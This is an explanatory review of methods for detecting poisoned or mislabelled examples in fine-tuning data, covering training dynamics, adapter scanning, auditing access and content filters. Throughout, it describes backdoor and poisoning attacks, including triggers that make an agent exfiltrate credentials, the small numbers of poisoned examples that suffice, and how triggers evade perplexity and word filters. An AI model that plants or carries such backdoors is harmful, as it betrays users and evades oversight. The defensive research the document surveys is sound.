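# Detecting poisoned or atypical training examples from the training dynamics of fine-tuned models

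## Fine-tuning, adapters, and what counts as a poisoned or atypical example

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a coding assistant, a support agent or a classifier for their own documents, at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The data often come from people the company does not know, such as contractors, users and contributors to public collections. Some examples will be wrong by accident, and an attacker may have added a few to make the fine-tuned model misbehave.

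Training dynamics are quantities tracked over a training run. For each example, they include how quickly the model's error on it falls, the direction in which it moves the weights, and how much it contributes to the total change in the weights. These quantities may reveal bad examples that look normal when read. Whether they do depends partly on how training works and partly on what "bad" means, which varies considerably.

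### One training step

In supervised fine-tuning an example is a pair: a prompt, and the response the model should learn to give. The model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position in the response it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the sum, over the tokens of the correct response, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave them:

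ℓ(x, y; θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and θ the weights. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. If training later lifts all three to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.32. (Many training programs also divide by the number of tokens, so that long responses do not dominate.)

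The per-example gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that one example calls for. Strictly, the gradient points towards higher loss, so training moves the other way. It does not move for one example at a time, though. The program draws a batch, averages the gradients of its examples, and takes one small step:

θ_new = θ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ

where n is the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ the gradient of example i, and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the average before applying it. In a batch of 32, a single poisoned example supplies one term in 32, and it counts for more than its share only if its gradient is unusually large or its neighbours' gradients cancel out. Ordinary training code never stores the separate terms. Anyone who wants them has to compute them on purpose.

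A gradient step on one training example also changes the loss on others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses this effect to compare examples. When the gradients of two examples point the same way, a small step on the first also lowers the loss on the second. A harmless-looking example and a harmful one can change the weights in similar directions, so training on the first can also lower the loss on the second.

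### Adapters

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many people who fine-tune do something cheaper. In low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed and training adjusts only a pair of small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is a small number that the user picks, and α is a constant that scales the change. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and training starts from the base model.

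A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 together, which is 256 times fewer than the full matrix. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using rank 4 and putting adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of about 10,000.

Adapter files are small enough to share easily. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can upload an adapter to a public repository, and that people download them based on benchmark scores. Someone who downloads one has the matrices A and B but usually none of the examples used to train them. Restricting each example's update to these two thin matrices also changes the signals a screener can use.

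### What a screener might be looking for

The best-known target is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built theirs from harmful questions that ended in three invented Latin words and were paired with compliant answers. They added an equal number of harmful questions without the words, paired with refusals, so that the model learns to refuse unless it sees the words. In the attack of Pallakonda and colleagues, the trigger is the year in the system message. When the year is 2026, the model carries out the user's request and also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials. Because a trigger like this contains no strange string, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle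 of Large Language Models*, prefer to treat triggers as a class of conditional patterns, including themes, templates and cues in another language.

Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are correct. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model classify any text that mentions James Bond as positive. One method was to label hostile sentences about him as positive. A careful human reader would catch this wrong-label (or "dirty-label") poison. The other method used only correct labels. They searched for positive sentences that mention the name often but that an existing model classifies as negative, such as a review that calls the characters "a bit bland" but says Bond saves the film. With 100 poisoned examples, the wrong-label version made the model misclassify 92.8% of negative test texts about Bond, and the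 correct-label version 55.6%. With 400 correct-label examples, the figure rose to 77.6%. The correct-label attack was weaker, but a defender can't detect it by looking for wrong labels, which is the most obvious check.

Some training examples do damage without any trigger. A model trained on harmful questions with helpful answers becomes more willing to answer harmful questions in general, and a filter that reads the text has a fair chance of spotting such examples. Innocent examples can have the same effect, which is harder to explain at first sight. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused essentially every harmful request in their test, on separate sets of 100 examples. After training on openly harmful examples, the model complied with 65.8% of harmful requests. Random examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, led to 13% compliance. Alpaca examples chosen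 for their similarity, inside the model, to harmful ones were mostly lists, bullet points and maths problems, and they led to 71%.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in models newer than Llama-2, namely Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and notes that standard toxicity filters miss the examples responsible. It attributes the problem to the fine-tuned model becoming more compliant in general, even though it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If that is right, nearly every example of an assistant following instructions contributes a little. A screener is then ranking examples by how much they contribute, and there may be no clear boundary between those that cause the problem and those that don't.

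Some examples stand out even though nobody planted them. A label error is an example whose answer is wrong. An ambiguous example has more than one defensible answer, like an email that two careful clerks would file in different folders. A rare but valid example is correct but unlike the rest, such as the only question in Welsh in a dataset of English support tickets. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) draws similar distinctions between mislabelled examples, outliers from another distribution, and examples that are atypical but legitimate. It defines a mislabelled example as one whose input resembles the others but whose label is wrong for that input. The right response to a label error is to correct it. An ambiguous example can perhaps be kept with a softer label, and a rare valid one should usually be kept, since it may be the only example that teaches the model about Welsh.

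### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Atypical training examples are not always poisoned, though some evidence suggests that poisoned examples tend to be atypical. Wan and colleagues describe their poisoned examples as outliers and found that the model learned them more slowly than the ordinary data. But their search for correct-label poison also repeatedly turned up examples that the original annotators had mislabelled, which the researchers had to remove by hand. Their scoring rule was selecting the same kind of examples as a label-error detector would, so a defender who uses a similar rule should expect to find a mixture of poisoned and mislabelled examples.

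Even among examples that nobody poisoned, mislabelled ones can be hard to tell from difficult ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that an image classifier's uncertainty about correctly labelled images falls steadily during training, while its uncertainty about mislabelled images stays high. It also stays high for some difficult images with correct labels, so uncertainty alone does not separate these from mislabelled images.

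Poisoned examples need not be atypical. In Pallakonda and colleagues' dataset, every poisoned conversation is a copy of a clean one with the year changed and one command added. These copies make up half the data, so they are not outliers. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a model learns depends on the mixture of examples, so inspecting them one by one cannot settle whether an example is poisoned.

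A screening method that finds atypical examples has several uses, but someone still needs to inspect the examples it flags. Some will be benign, and an attacker who knows about the method can try to keep poisoned examples from being flagged.

### Why a handful of examples matters

In 2023, working with models of up to 11 billion parameters, Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000 to change a model's behaviour on thirteen classification tasks that they had not poisoned. It remained unclear whether an attacker would need more poisoned examples as datasets grew. Most earlier work had reported poison as a percentage of the dataset, which suggests that bigger datasets are safer.

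Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

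Their other experiments matter more for screening fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, while the amount of clean data made little difference. They also used OpenAI's public interface to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German after a trigger. That attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so poisoned examples made up less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

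The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training setup. Lowering the learning rate sixteenfold raised it from 20 to 90 in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. Poisoning worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run, and enough clean training afterwards could remove their effect. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Later work supports this caution, having found both lower and higher numbers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 23 poisoned examples in an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 15 or fewer at 7 billion parameters, with accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Pallakonda and colleagues needed far more for their credential-stealing agent. Across 161 runs, no attack succeeded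 with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

They too found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the data. The clearest case where dilution does seem to help the defender comes from pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 poisoned documents into a corpus of 100 billion tokens. After all the later training, the model ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. This result comes from a single run, and the behaviour was demanding.

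When fine-tuning, it is safest to assume that a few dozen bad examples can be enough to teach a model a simple behaviour, and that adding clean data will not remove their effect. Adding clean data also makes the bad examples harder to find.

### Scoring a detector

How much harder is a matter of arithmetic, and Wan and colleagues' own defence provides the numbers. They trained a model for two epochs (two passes through the data) on a set with 100 wrong-label poisoned examples, ranked all the examples by loss, and removed the highest. To catch half the poison they had to remove 6.3% of the training set. Taking the set as 5,000 examples in all, that comes to roughly this:

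| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Clean | 265 | 4,635 | 4,900 |
| Total | 315 | 4,685 | 5,000 |

*Recall* is the share of bad examples that the filter catches, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 50 out of 315, or 16%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.24, and it is low if either one is low. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because the filter classifies 93.7% of the examples correctly, while one that flagged nothing would get 98%.

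All of these depend on the threshold for flagging an example, except *AUC*, which is the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Using the flags in the table as the only scores and counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.72. The full ranking by loss would have its own AUC.

AUC also doesn't account for how rare the bad examples are, so it can mislead. If the same 100 poisoned examples were among 99,900 clean ones and the filter's error rates stayed the same, recall would still be 50% and AUC would not change. But the filter would flag about 5,400 clean examples along with the 50 poisoned ones, and precision would fall below 1%. If the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays fixed as datasets grow, defenders will gradually end up in this situation.

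*Attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, so it is a property of the trained model. After Wan and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained, the rate fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and ordinary validation accuracy fell by 3.0%. Catching half the poison removed more than half of the attack, presumably because the remaining examples were barely enough to plant the behaviour. Losing half would have mattered little to an attacker who had planted 1,000 examples. The filter was also fragile. When it used a model trained for six epochs, which had by then learned the poison too, it had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half the poison.

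Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define success differently. Hu, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command, while He and colleagues count responses that a judging model gives the top score for harmfulness. Souly and colleagues also report two figures that are useful alongside any success rate. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is how often it behaves normally when the input contains something that only resembles the trigger.

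### Three ways to look

Methods for finding poisoned or atypical examples fall into three families. *Data cleaning* checks the content of examples for duplicates, odd strings, toxic text and labels that a second reader disputes. It needs no training run, but it works poorly when poisoned examples read like the rest of the data. Methods based on *training dynamics* track each example's loss, gradient or effect on the weights as the target model trains, and look for examples that behave differently from the rest. *Influence functions* usually start with a behaviour that someone has already noticed and estimate how the model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight.

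Cleaning requires the data, watching the training dynamics requires the training run or the means to repeat it, and estimating influence requires the data, the model and an example of the bad behaviour. Someone who has only a downloaded adapter has the model but none of the other requirements.

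## Establishing what access the screener has

A screener without the necessary access can't use many detection methods, however accurate they are. The table below lists what the main methods need. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A trusted clean set is a collection of examples that someone has checked. Reference adapters are adapters of known origin, trained on the same base model, that show what a normal adapter looks like.

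| Method | Examples | Control of training | Saved checkpoints | Per-example gradients | Trusted clean set | Known bad behaviour | Base model | Reference adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning by content | yes | no | no | no | helps | no | no | no |
| Tracking loss and confidence | yes | yes, or checkpoints | yes, or control | no | helps | no | yes | no |
| Comparing gradients | yes | no | helps | yes | for some versions | no | yes | no |
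| Down-weighting suspect examples during training | yes | yes | no | no | yes | its general type | yes | no |
| Influence functions | yes | no | helps | yes | no | yes | for adapters | no |
| Scanning adapter weights | no | no | no | no | no | no | to train references | yes |
| Comparing outputs | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes, to query | no |

Influence functions, weight scanning and output comparison also need the finished model or adapter. Anyone with the examples and a copy of the weights can compute per-example gradients without separate permission. A trusted clean set is harder to get because a person has to vouch for it.

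### A team training on scraped data

A team that fine-tunes a model on text it collected from the web has the examples and the base model and runs the training itself, so it can log losses, save checkpoints and compute gradients at any point. It usually has no trusted clean set, and before training there is no bad behaviour to trace.

Some gradient filters suit this position well. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that scores each example before training begins, using the gradient at the model's output layer, and needs no clean set. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so 100,000 examples would take 33 to 83 minutes. The team would learn much less from the averaged update in ordinary training.

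### What a combined update can and cannot show

Suppose a model has only two weights, so that each gradient is a pair of numbers. A batch holds 99 clean examples whose gradients average (1, 0) and one poisoned example with gradient (0, 5). The mean is

(99 × (1, 0) + (0, 5)) / 100 = (0.99, 0.05)

This batch points about 3 degrees away from the clean direction. A screener who knew that clean batches rarely differ from that direction by more than one degree would have good reason to suspect it.

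Now suppose the batch holds five poisoned examples, each with gradient (0, 1), and 95 clean ones whose gradients average (99/95, 0). The gradients again sum to (99, 5), so the mean is again (0.99, 0.05). From the mean alone, a screener can't distinguish one strong poisoned example from five mild ones, or either case from a clean batch in which five examples from a rare topic happen to have gradient (0, 1). Even a screener who knew that exactly one example was poisoned couldn't identify it, because the mean is the same whichever example contributed the (0, 5).

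Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, respond to this mixing by giving each example a weight before training combines the gradients.

A finished adapter combines far more contributions from training examples. After 1,000 steps with 100 examples each, the final weight change is the result of 100,000 contributions. The change as a whole may look abnormal, and a scanner may be right to reject the adapter, but the weights alone do not identify which training examples are responsible.

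### What checkpoints and batch order add

Checkpoints divide a training run into shorter stretches. With a dataset of 10,000 examples in batches of 100, one epoch has 100 steps. If the team saves a checkpoint every ten steps and sees an odd change between two of them, 1,000 examples could be responsible. With a checkpoint at every step, the number falls to 100. Without a log of which examples went into each batch, the screener learns when the odd change happened but not which examples to inspect.

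A second epoch in a new random order narrows the search further. If one poisoned example visibly disturbs its batch in both epochs, the two disturbed batches will share that example and, on average, about one clean one. The method quickly becomes less precise as the number of poisoned examples grows. With ten of them in ten different batches each time, the two sets of disturbed batches share the ten poisoned examples and roughly 98 clean ones. The method also assumes that a single example can visibly disturb its batch, and many can't. The even spread that worked best for Souly and colleagues' attacks is also the least convenient arrangement for this search.

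A screener who has both the checkpoints and the dataset can run every example through each checkpoint and compute its loss and gradient at that stage of training. This recovers much of what the training team would have seen by logging the run. If the screener also knows the batch order, they can tell which examples the model had already trained on at each checkpoint. This matters because the loss on an example tends to drop once the model has trained on it.

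Optimisers such as Adam include a running average of earlier gradients in each step, so the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints partly reflects previous batches. To separate out the effect of those batches, the screener needs the optimiser's saved state as well as the weights.

### A provider of fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service takes a customer's file, trains a copy of the provider's model on it and hosts the result. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests and relies on the refusals surviving the customer's run rather than repeating that expensive step. The provider has access to the examples, the base model and normally the whole training run, but the person who supplied the data may be the attacker.

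Microsoft's documentation describes two checks in its fine-tuning service. The first examines the uploaded data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The second tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. If the data fails the first check, the customer gets a list of the categories of harm found. This list helps customers fix the file, but it could also help someone disguise harmful content.

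Li and colleagues tested an attack that a check of the data is unlikely to catch. They trained small instruction-tuned models on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs in two stages, for ten epochs and then twenty, so that the models overfitted (memorised the few examples they saw). This substantially weakened the models' refusals. Li and colleagues recommend defences inside the training process, such as monitoring training dynamics or limiting overfitting.

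In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how useful each kind of access is to a provider. They gave a language model tools for investigating a fine-tuning job and asked it to score the job's risk from 0 to 10. They tested eight attacks that basic content moderation of the data does not detect and five benign jobs, auditing each job 20 times with every set of tools.

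| What the auditing model could use | Attacks detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Queries to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| A fixed benchmark of harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, queries and a benchmark it could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Access to the data helped partly because the auditor could use it to work out what to ask. In one case the auditor worked out a cipher from three training examples and then asked both the original and fine-tuned models, in cipher, how to make a bomb. The fine-tuned model answered, while the original gave a confused reply.

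The top figure is fragile because there were only 100 benign audits for each set of tools, so a 1% false positive rate means a single audit. With no false positives allowed, the full set of tools detected 6.2% of attacks, compared with 45.3% for the combination in the row above. None of the tools exposed losses or gradients, though a provider could log both, so the experiment doesn't show what training dynamics would have added.

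Some providers do not control the training loop. In Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, the customer writes it and the company runs the infrastructure. A defence that changes the loss or reweights examples would therefore need the customer's cooperation, which an attacker has no reason to give.

### The assumption of a trusted safety set

Much recent work on these services assumes that the provider also has a trusted set of harmful prompts paired with safe responses. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) assumes a small one and notes that earlier defences do the same. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the safety set in place of labels marking which uploads are harmful. Its method trains the model on the safety set and the customer's data together and keeps a weight for each customer example. An example's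 weight falls if the model still fits it poorly while also learning the safe responses.

Some defences also assume the provider has a set of harmful prompts with compliant answers. Nguyen and colleagues make this assumption, as do Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Surgery*, who observe that both kinds of data are publicly available. Hu, Shen and colleagues don't use a harmful set, arguing that a provider can't easily collect examples of attacks it hasn't yet seen.

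It is reasonable to assume that a provider has some safety data, since it must have used some to teach its model to refuse. It is less safe to assume that these data closely resemble the attack. In the experiments of Liu, Lin and colleagues, the provider's harmful examples and the attacker's came from the same collection, so the defender had a sample of the attack data that a real attacker would not provide. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) uses a harder setting, in which the harmful prompts in the customer's data follow a different distribution from the provider's. The provider has 5,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and 5,000 harmless ones.

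A safety set also limits what behavior counts as bad. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it is most useful against attacks that make the model comply with them. A model could respond correctly to every prompt in the set and still steal credentials, as Pallakonda and colleagues' agent does, or approve of anything that mentions James Bond.

These threat models mostly describe the poison as a fixed fraction of the upload, made up of harmful questions with compliant answers, which are the easiest kind for a content filter to find. Hu, Shen and colleagues also report that harmfulness stays low when the attacker uses benign examples, so a safety set can help against less obvious attacks on refusal. Their result is still weak evidence about backdoors whose behaviour is unrelated to refusal.

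### A buyer of a finished adapter

A buyer can usually get the base model as well as the adapter. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, note that even the sites hosting adapters rarely have the original datasets. Without those datasets, the buyer can't use any method in the table that needs examples.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares the two remaining options. The buyer can run the adapter on probe prompts, which works only if some of them come close to the unknown trigger, or compute statistics from the adapter's matrices without running the model. For the second option, the buyer also needs reference statistics from other adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrate their scanner on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and they assume an attacker who is not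 trying to evade it. A buyer with one suspect adapter would have to train 500 others or find someone who already had.

Either way, the verdict applies to the whole adapter. The buyer can throw the adapter away or ask the seller for the training data, but can't remove the bad examples and retrain.

### An auditor with API access only

An auditor who can only send prompts can still learn something if the base model is available for comparison. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples made a model insert certain content whenever it did a particular task, for example mentioning Guatemala whenever it wrote poetry.

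For each of 141 candidate tasks, the method gives the base and fine-tuned models the same text and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. On the three tasks with the largest differences, it samples responses from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and none of the base model's. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had succeeded, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. The probability comparison needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which many APIs return.

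The method depends heavily on its list of candidate tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the attacked task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. When it succeeds, it outputs a task and some suspicious content, but not the row numbers of the poisoned examples. Someone who holds the data could search for that content, or use the behaviour as the starting point for an influence function.

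More access to the model would not necessarily have helped. Sun and colleagues also tried reading the internal states of both models, and this located the attacked task no better than the output probabilities did. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that the benefit of greater access varied across three other auditing tasks, none of which involved finding poison. Access to a classifier's internals was decisive for spotting responses that its developer had falsified, but extra queries and computing power mattered more for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. They also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

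An auditor may not even get API access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the only outside investigators had six days and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved.

### Verifying which data the model used

Every method that starts from the examples assumes that they are the ones the model was trained on. A team that collected its own data can be fairly sure of this, but an auditor who receives a dataset from a company can't be, since the company could have removed or changed examples before handing it over.

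*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this problem with a signed record that the trainer can add to but not rewrite. For each step, the record holds a hash of the batch (a short code that changes if the data change) and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The system replays a random sample of steps to check that the declared batch produces the recorded change. An outside verifier can then ask whether a given example was in the training data. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system replayed 1% of steps and lengthened training of the largest model by at most 19%.

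A simpler ledger, like the one in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), shows that nobody has altered the records, but it does not check that the training ran as the records describe. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use a slower method that produces a cryptographic proof for every step of adapter training, taking about 17 to 31 seconds a step.

Liu and Sharma use "poisoning" to mean data that the trainer used without declaring it, so 50 harmless examples added in secret would count. In most attacks on fine-tuning data, however, the trainer is honest and the data supplier is not. If a team scrapes 100,000 examples, 50 of them planted by an attacker, and declares all 100,000, the record will be valid and the backdoor will still work.

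Whether a screener detects undeclared data also depends on how the trainer spreads them across training steps. If replay were the only safeguard, checking 1% of steps would give about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of catching a trainer who had altered 250 separate steps. Packing the same data into five steps would cut that chance to about 5%. Liu and Sharma spread the changes uniformly in their tests of undeclared data.

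Such a record helps a screener mainly because it fixes the dataset and the batch order. A screener who receives the examples and a set of checkpoints can use it to confirm that they are genuine before computing losses and gradients from them. The screener still needs the checkpoints, because the record's fingerprints do not contain the full weights.

A system called ZkAudit comes closer to addressing the two questions together. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, the provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on those data. Auditors can then choose a function and request its result. In principle that function could be a poison detector, but the proof would show only that the detector ran correctly, and the detector could still miss poisoned examples or flag clean ones.

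## Cleaning the data by its content first

Anyone who has the training examples can start by checking their content. Most of these checks take little compute, and they don't require knowing which model will be trained on the data.

### Provenance and duplicates

A sensible first step is to find out where the examples came from and whether anyone has changed them since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of a dataset's origin and later changes, and checking cryptographic hashes at download. Some public datasets contain only web addresses, not the content itself. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put something else at the same address. According to the guidance, this can cost as little as $60. If the curator stored a hash of each item, the downloader can discard whatever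 no longer matches.

A matching hash shows only that an example is the one the curator recorded, so it does not protect against a contributor whose examples were malicious from the start. But if a later check finds ten bad examples from one contributor, the screener can use the record of origins to find and read that contributor's other examples.

Deduplication comes next. Hashing finds exact copies, and fuzzy matching or clustering finds copies that differ in formatting or a few words. The agencies recommend deduplication mainly because duplicates cause overfitting, but it can also expose some attacks. In the credential-stealing dataset of Pallakonda and colleagues, each poisoned conversation is a clean one with a different year and an extra command. A near-duplicate search should pair the two, and comparing them would reveal the command. The screener has to look at the pairs, though, because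 a program that deletes one of each might keep the poisoned copy. An attacker can also avoid this kind of detection by leaving out the originals.

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference to whether their fine-tuning attacks succeeded. For fine-tuning, this casts doubt on one recommendation in the guidance from NSA and its partners, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison.

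### Odd words and perplexity

Comparing word counts in the training data with word frequencies in ordinary text can expose a trigger made of unusual words. For example, three invented Latin words that appear together in 50 examples will stand out. The comparison will not expose triggers that are common in ordinary text, such as the year 2026 or the name James Bond.

Perplexity extends this idea from single words to whole texts. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and people commonly use it as a measure of fluency. For a text of T tokens w₁ … w_T, it is

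PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. The probabilities come from a separate language model, often a small one, so screening doesn't require the model that will be fine-tuned. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its perplexity is 2.15, as if the model were choosing between about two equally likely tokens at each step. Adding a fourth token with a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 17.8. Adding the same token to a text of 200 similar tokens raises it only from 2.15 to 2.25, so an odd token is much easier to detect in a short text.

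Some triggers make a text more fluent. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) measured how four kinds of trigger changed the perplexity of short film reviews. Inserting rare tokens raised it by 413 on average, and rewriting the review in a distinctive style raised it by 228. But inserting a complete sentence lowered it by 142, and rewriting the review to fit a fixed sentence structure lowered it by 167. A filter that discards the least fluent text would be more likely to keep these last two kinds of poison than the clean originals.

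Cui and colleagues also tested two filters that search for suspicious words. ONION looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, and BKI looks for words that strongly affect a trained model's prediction. Both greatly weakened backdoors that used rare words or an inserted sentence, but neither helped when the trigger was a sentence structure or a style, because no particular word activated the backdoor.

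A perplexity filter can flag many good examples along with the poisoned ones, as an early test on language data shows. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a model classify negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive, using poisoned examples that never mentioned the film. They produced these examples by replacing words one at a time, which left broken English such as "J flows brilliant is great" that a fluency test should be well suited to catch. They ranked 6,970 training examples by their perplexity under GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and averaged the results over three trigger phrases. The 622 examples with the highest perplexity included 18 of the 50 poisoned examples and 604 good ones.

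A random sample of 622 examples would have contained four or five poisoned ones, so the ranking helped. But 97% of the inspected examples were clean. Many were complicated sentences, including one that began "appropriately cynical social commentary aside". The result is now mainly of historical interest, because an attacker can ask a modern language model to write fluent poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues' correct-label attack already used readable sentences about James Bond in 2023.

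Wallace and colleagues did better with a second ranking, which ordered training examples by how close they were to a misclassified test sentence in the poisoned model's internal representations. Inspecting 1,555 examples in that order uncovered 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. But to use this ranking, a defender must already know the trigger and have a model that misbehaves.

### Text anomaly detectors

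A text anomaly detector learns what most of a dataset looks like and gives a high score to texts that don't fit. It can therefore detect an unusual topic or format even when every sentence is fluent.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three such detectors on 5,040 benign maths examples and 100 poisoned ones meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' questions. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks at the word and sequence level. SIK converts text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) into sparse features. Furukawa and Oprea applied each detector to the instructions, the responses and the two together, and each time flagged the examples with the top 2% of scores.

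The best result was an F1 of 0.378, from CVDD on the responses. Its precision was 36.9% and its recall 38.8%, so about 38 of the roughly 103 flagged examples were poisoned. Five of the nine combinations found no poisoned examples, and CVDD also found none when it used only the instructions. The poisoned responses were themselves maths questions, which is unusual in a dataset of solutions and probably explains why CVDD did better on responses.

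The test also favored the detectors, because the 2% cut-off matched the true share of poison, which a real screener would have to guess. Still, reading 103 examples to find 38 poisoned ones is manageable, and after finding even a few, the screener would know what to search for in the rest.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can read each example and decide whether it belongs in the dataset, which works fairly well for ordinary quality control. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to score question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and kept only those with a perfect score. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had called ill-formed. It also shrank one test set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554, a loss of between a quarter and a third of the data.

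Judges do much worse when the poison is well written. Furukawa and Oprea asked a judge to assess each pair in their maths dataset for relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples with a precision of 1.7%. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 240 examples to find four poisoned ones, and wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the benign examples. About 1.9% of the dataset was poisoned, so choosing examples at random would have been slightly more precise. Most of the poisoned examples passed because a request for a maths question followed by a sensible maths question meets all five criteria.

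One remedy is to have the judge look for patterns across the dataset before it assesses individual rows. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a filter in which a model reads up to 1,000 sampled examples to identify suspicious themes, then flags the rows that match them. The model is instructed to avoid false positives.

The auditing agent of Egler and colleagues judges the dataset as a whole. Given only the training data, it had a detection rate of 23.1% at a 1% false positive rate and 43.1% at 5%. At a 5% false positive rate, a service that received 1,000 honest uploads would have to investigate about 50 of them.

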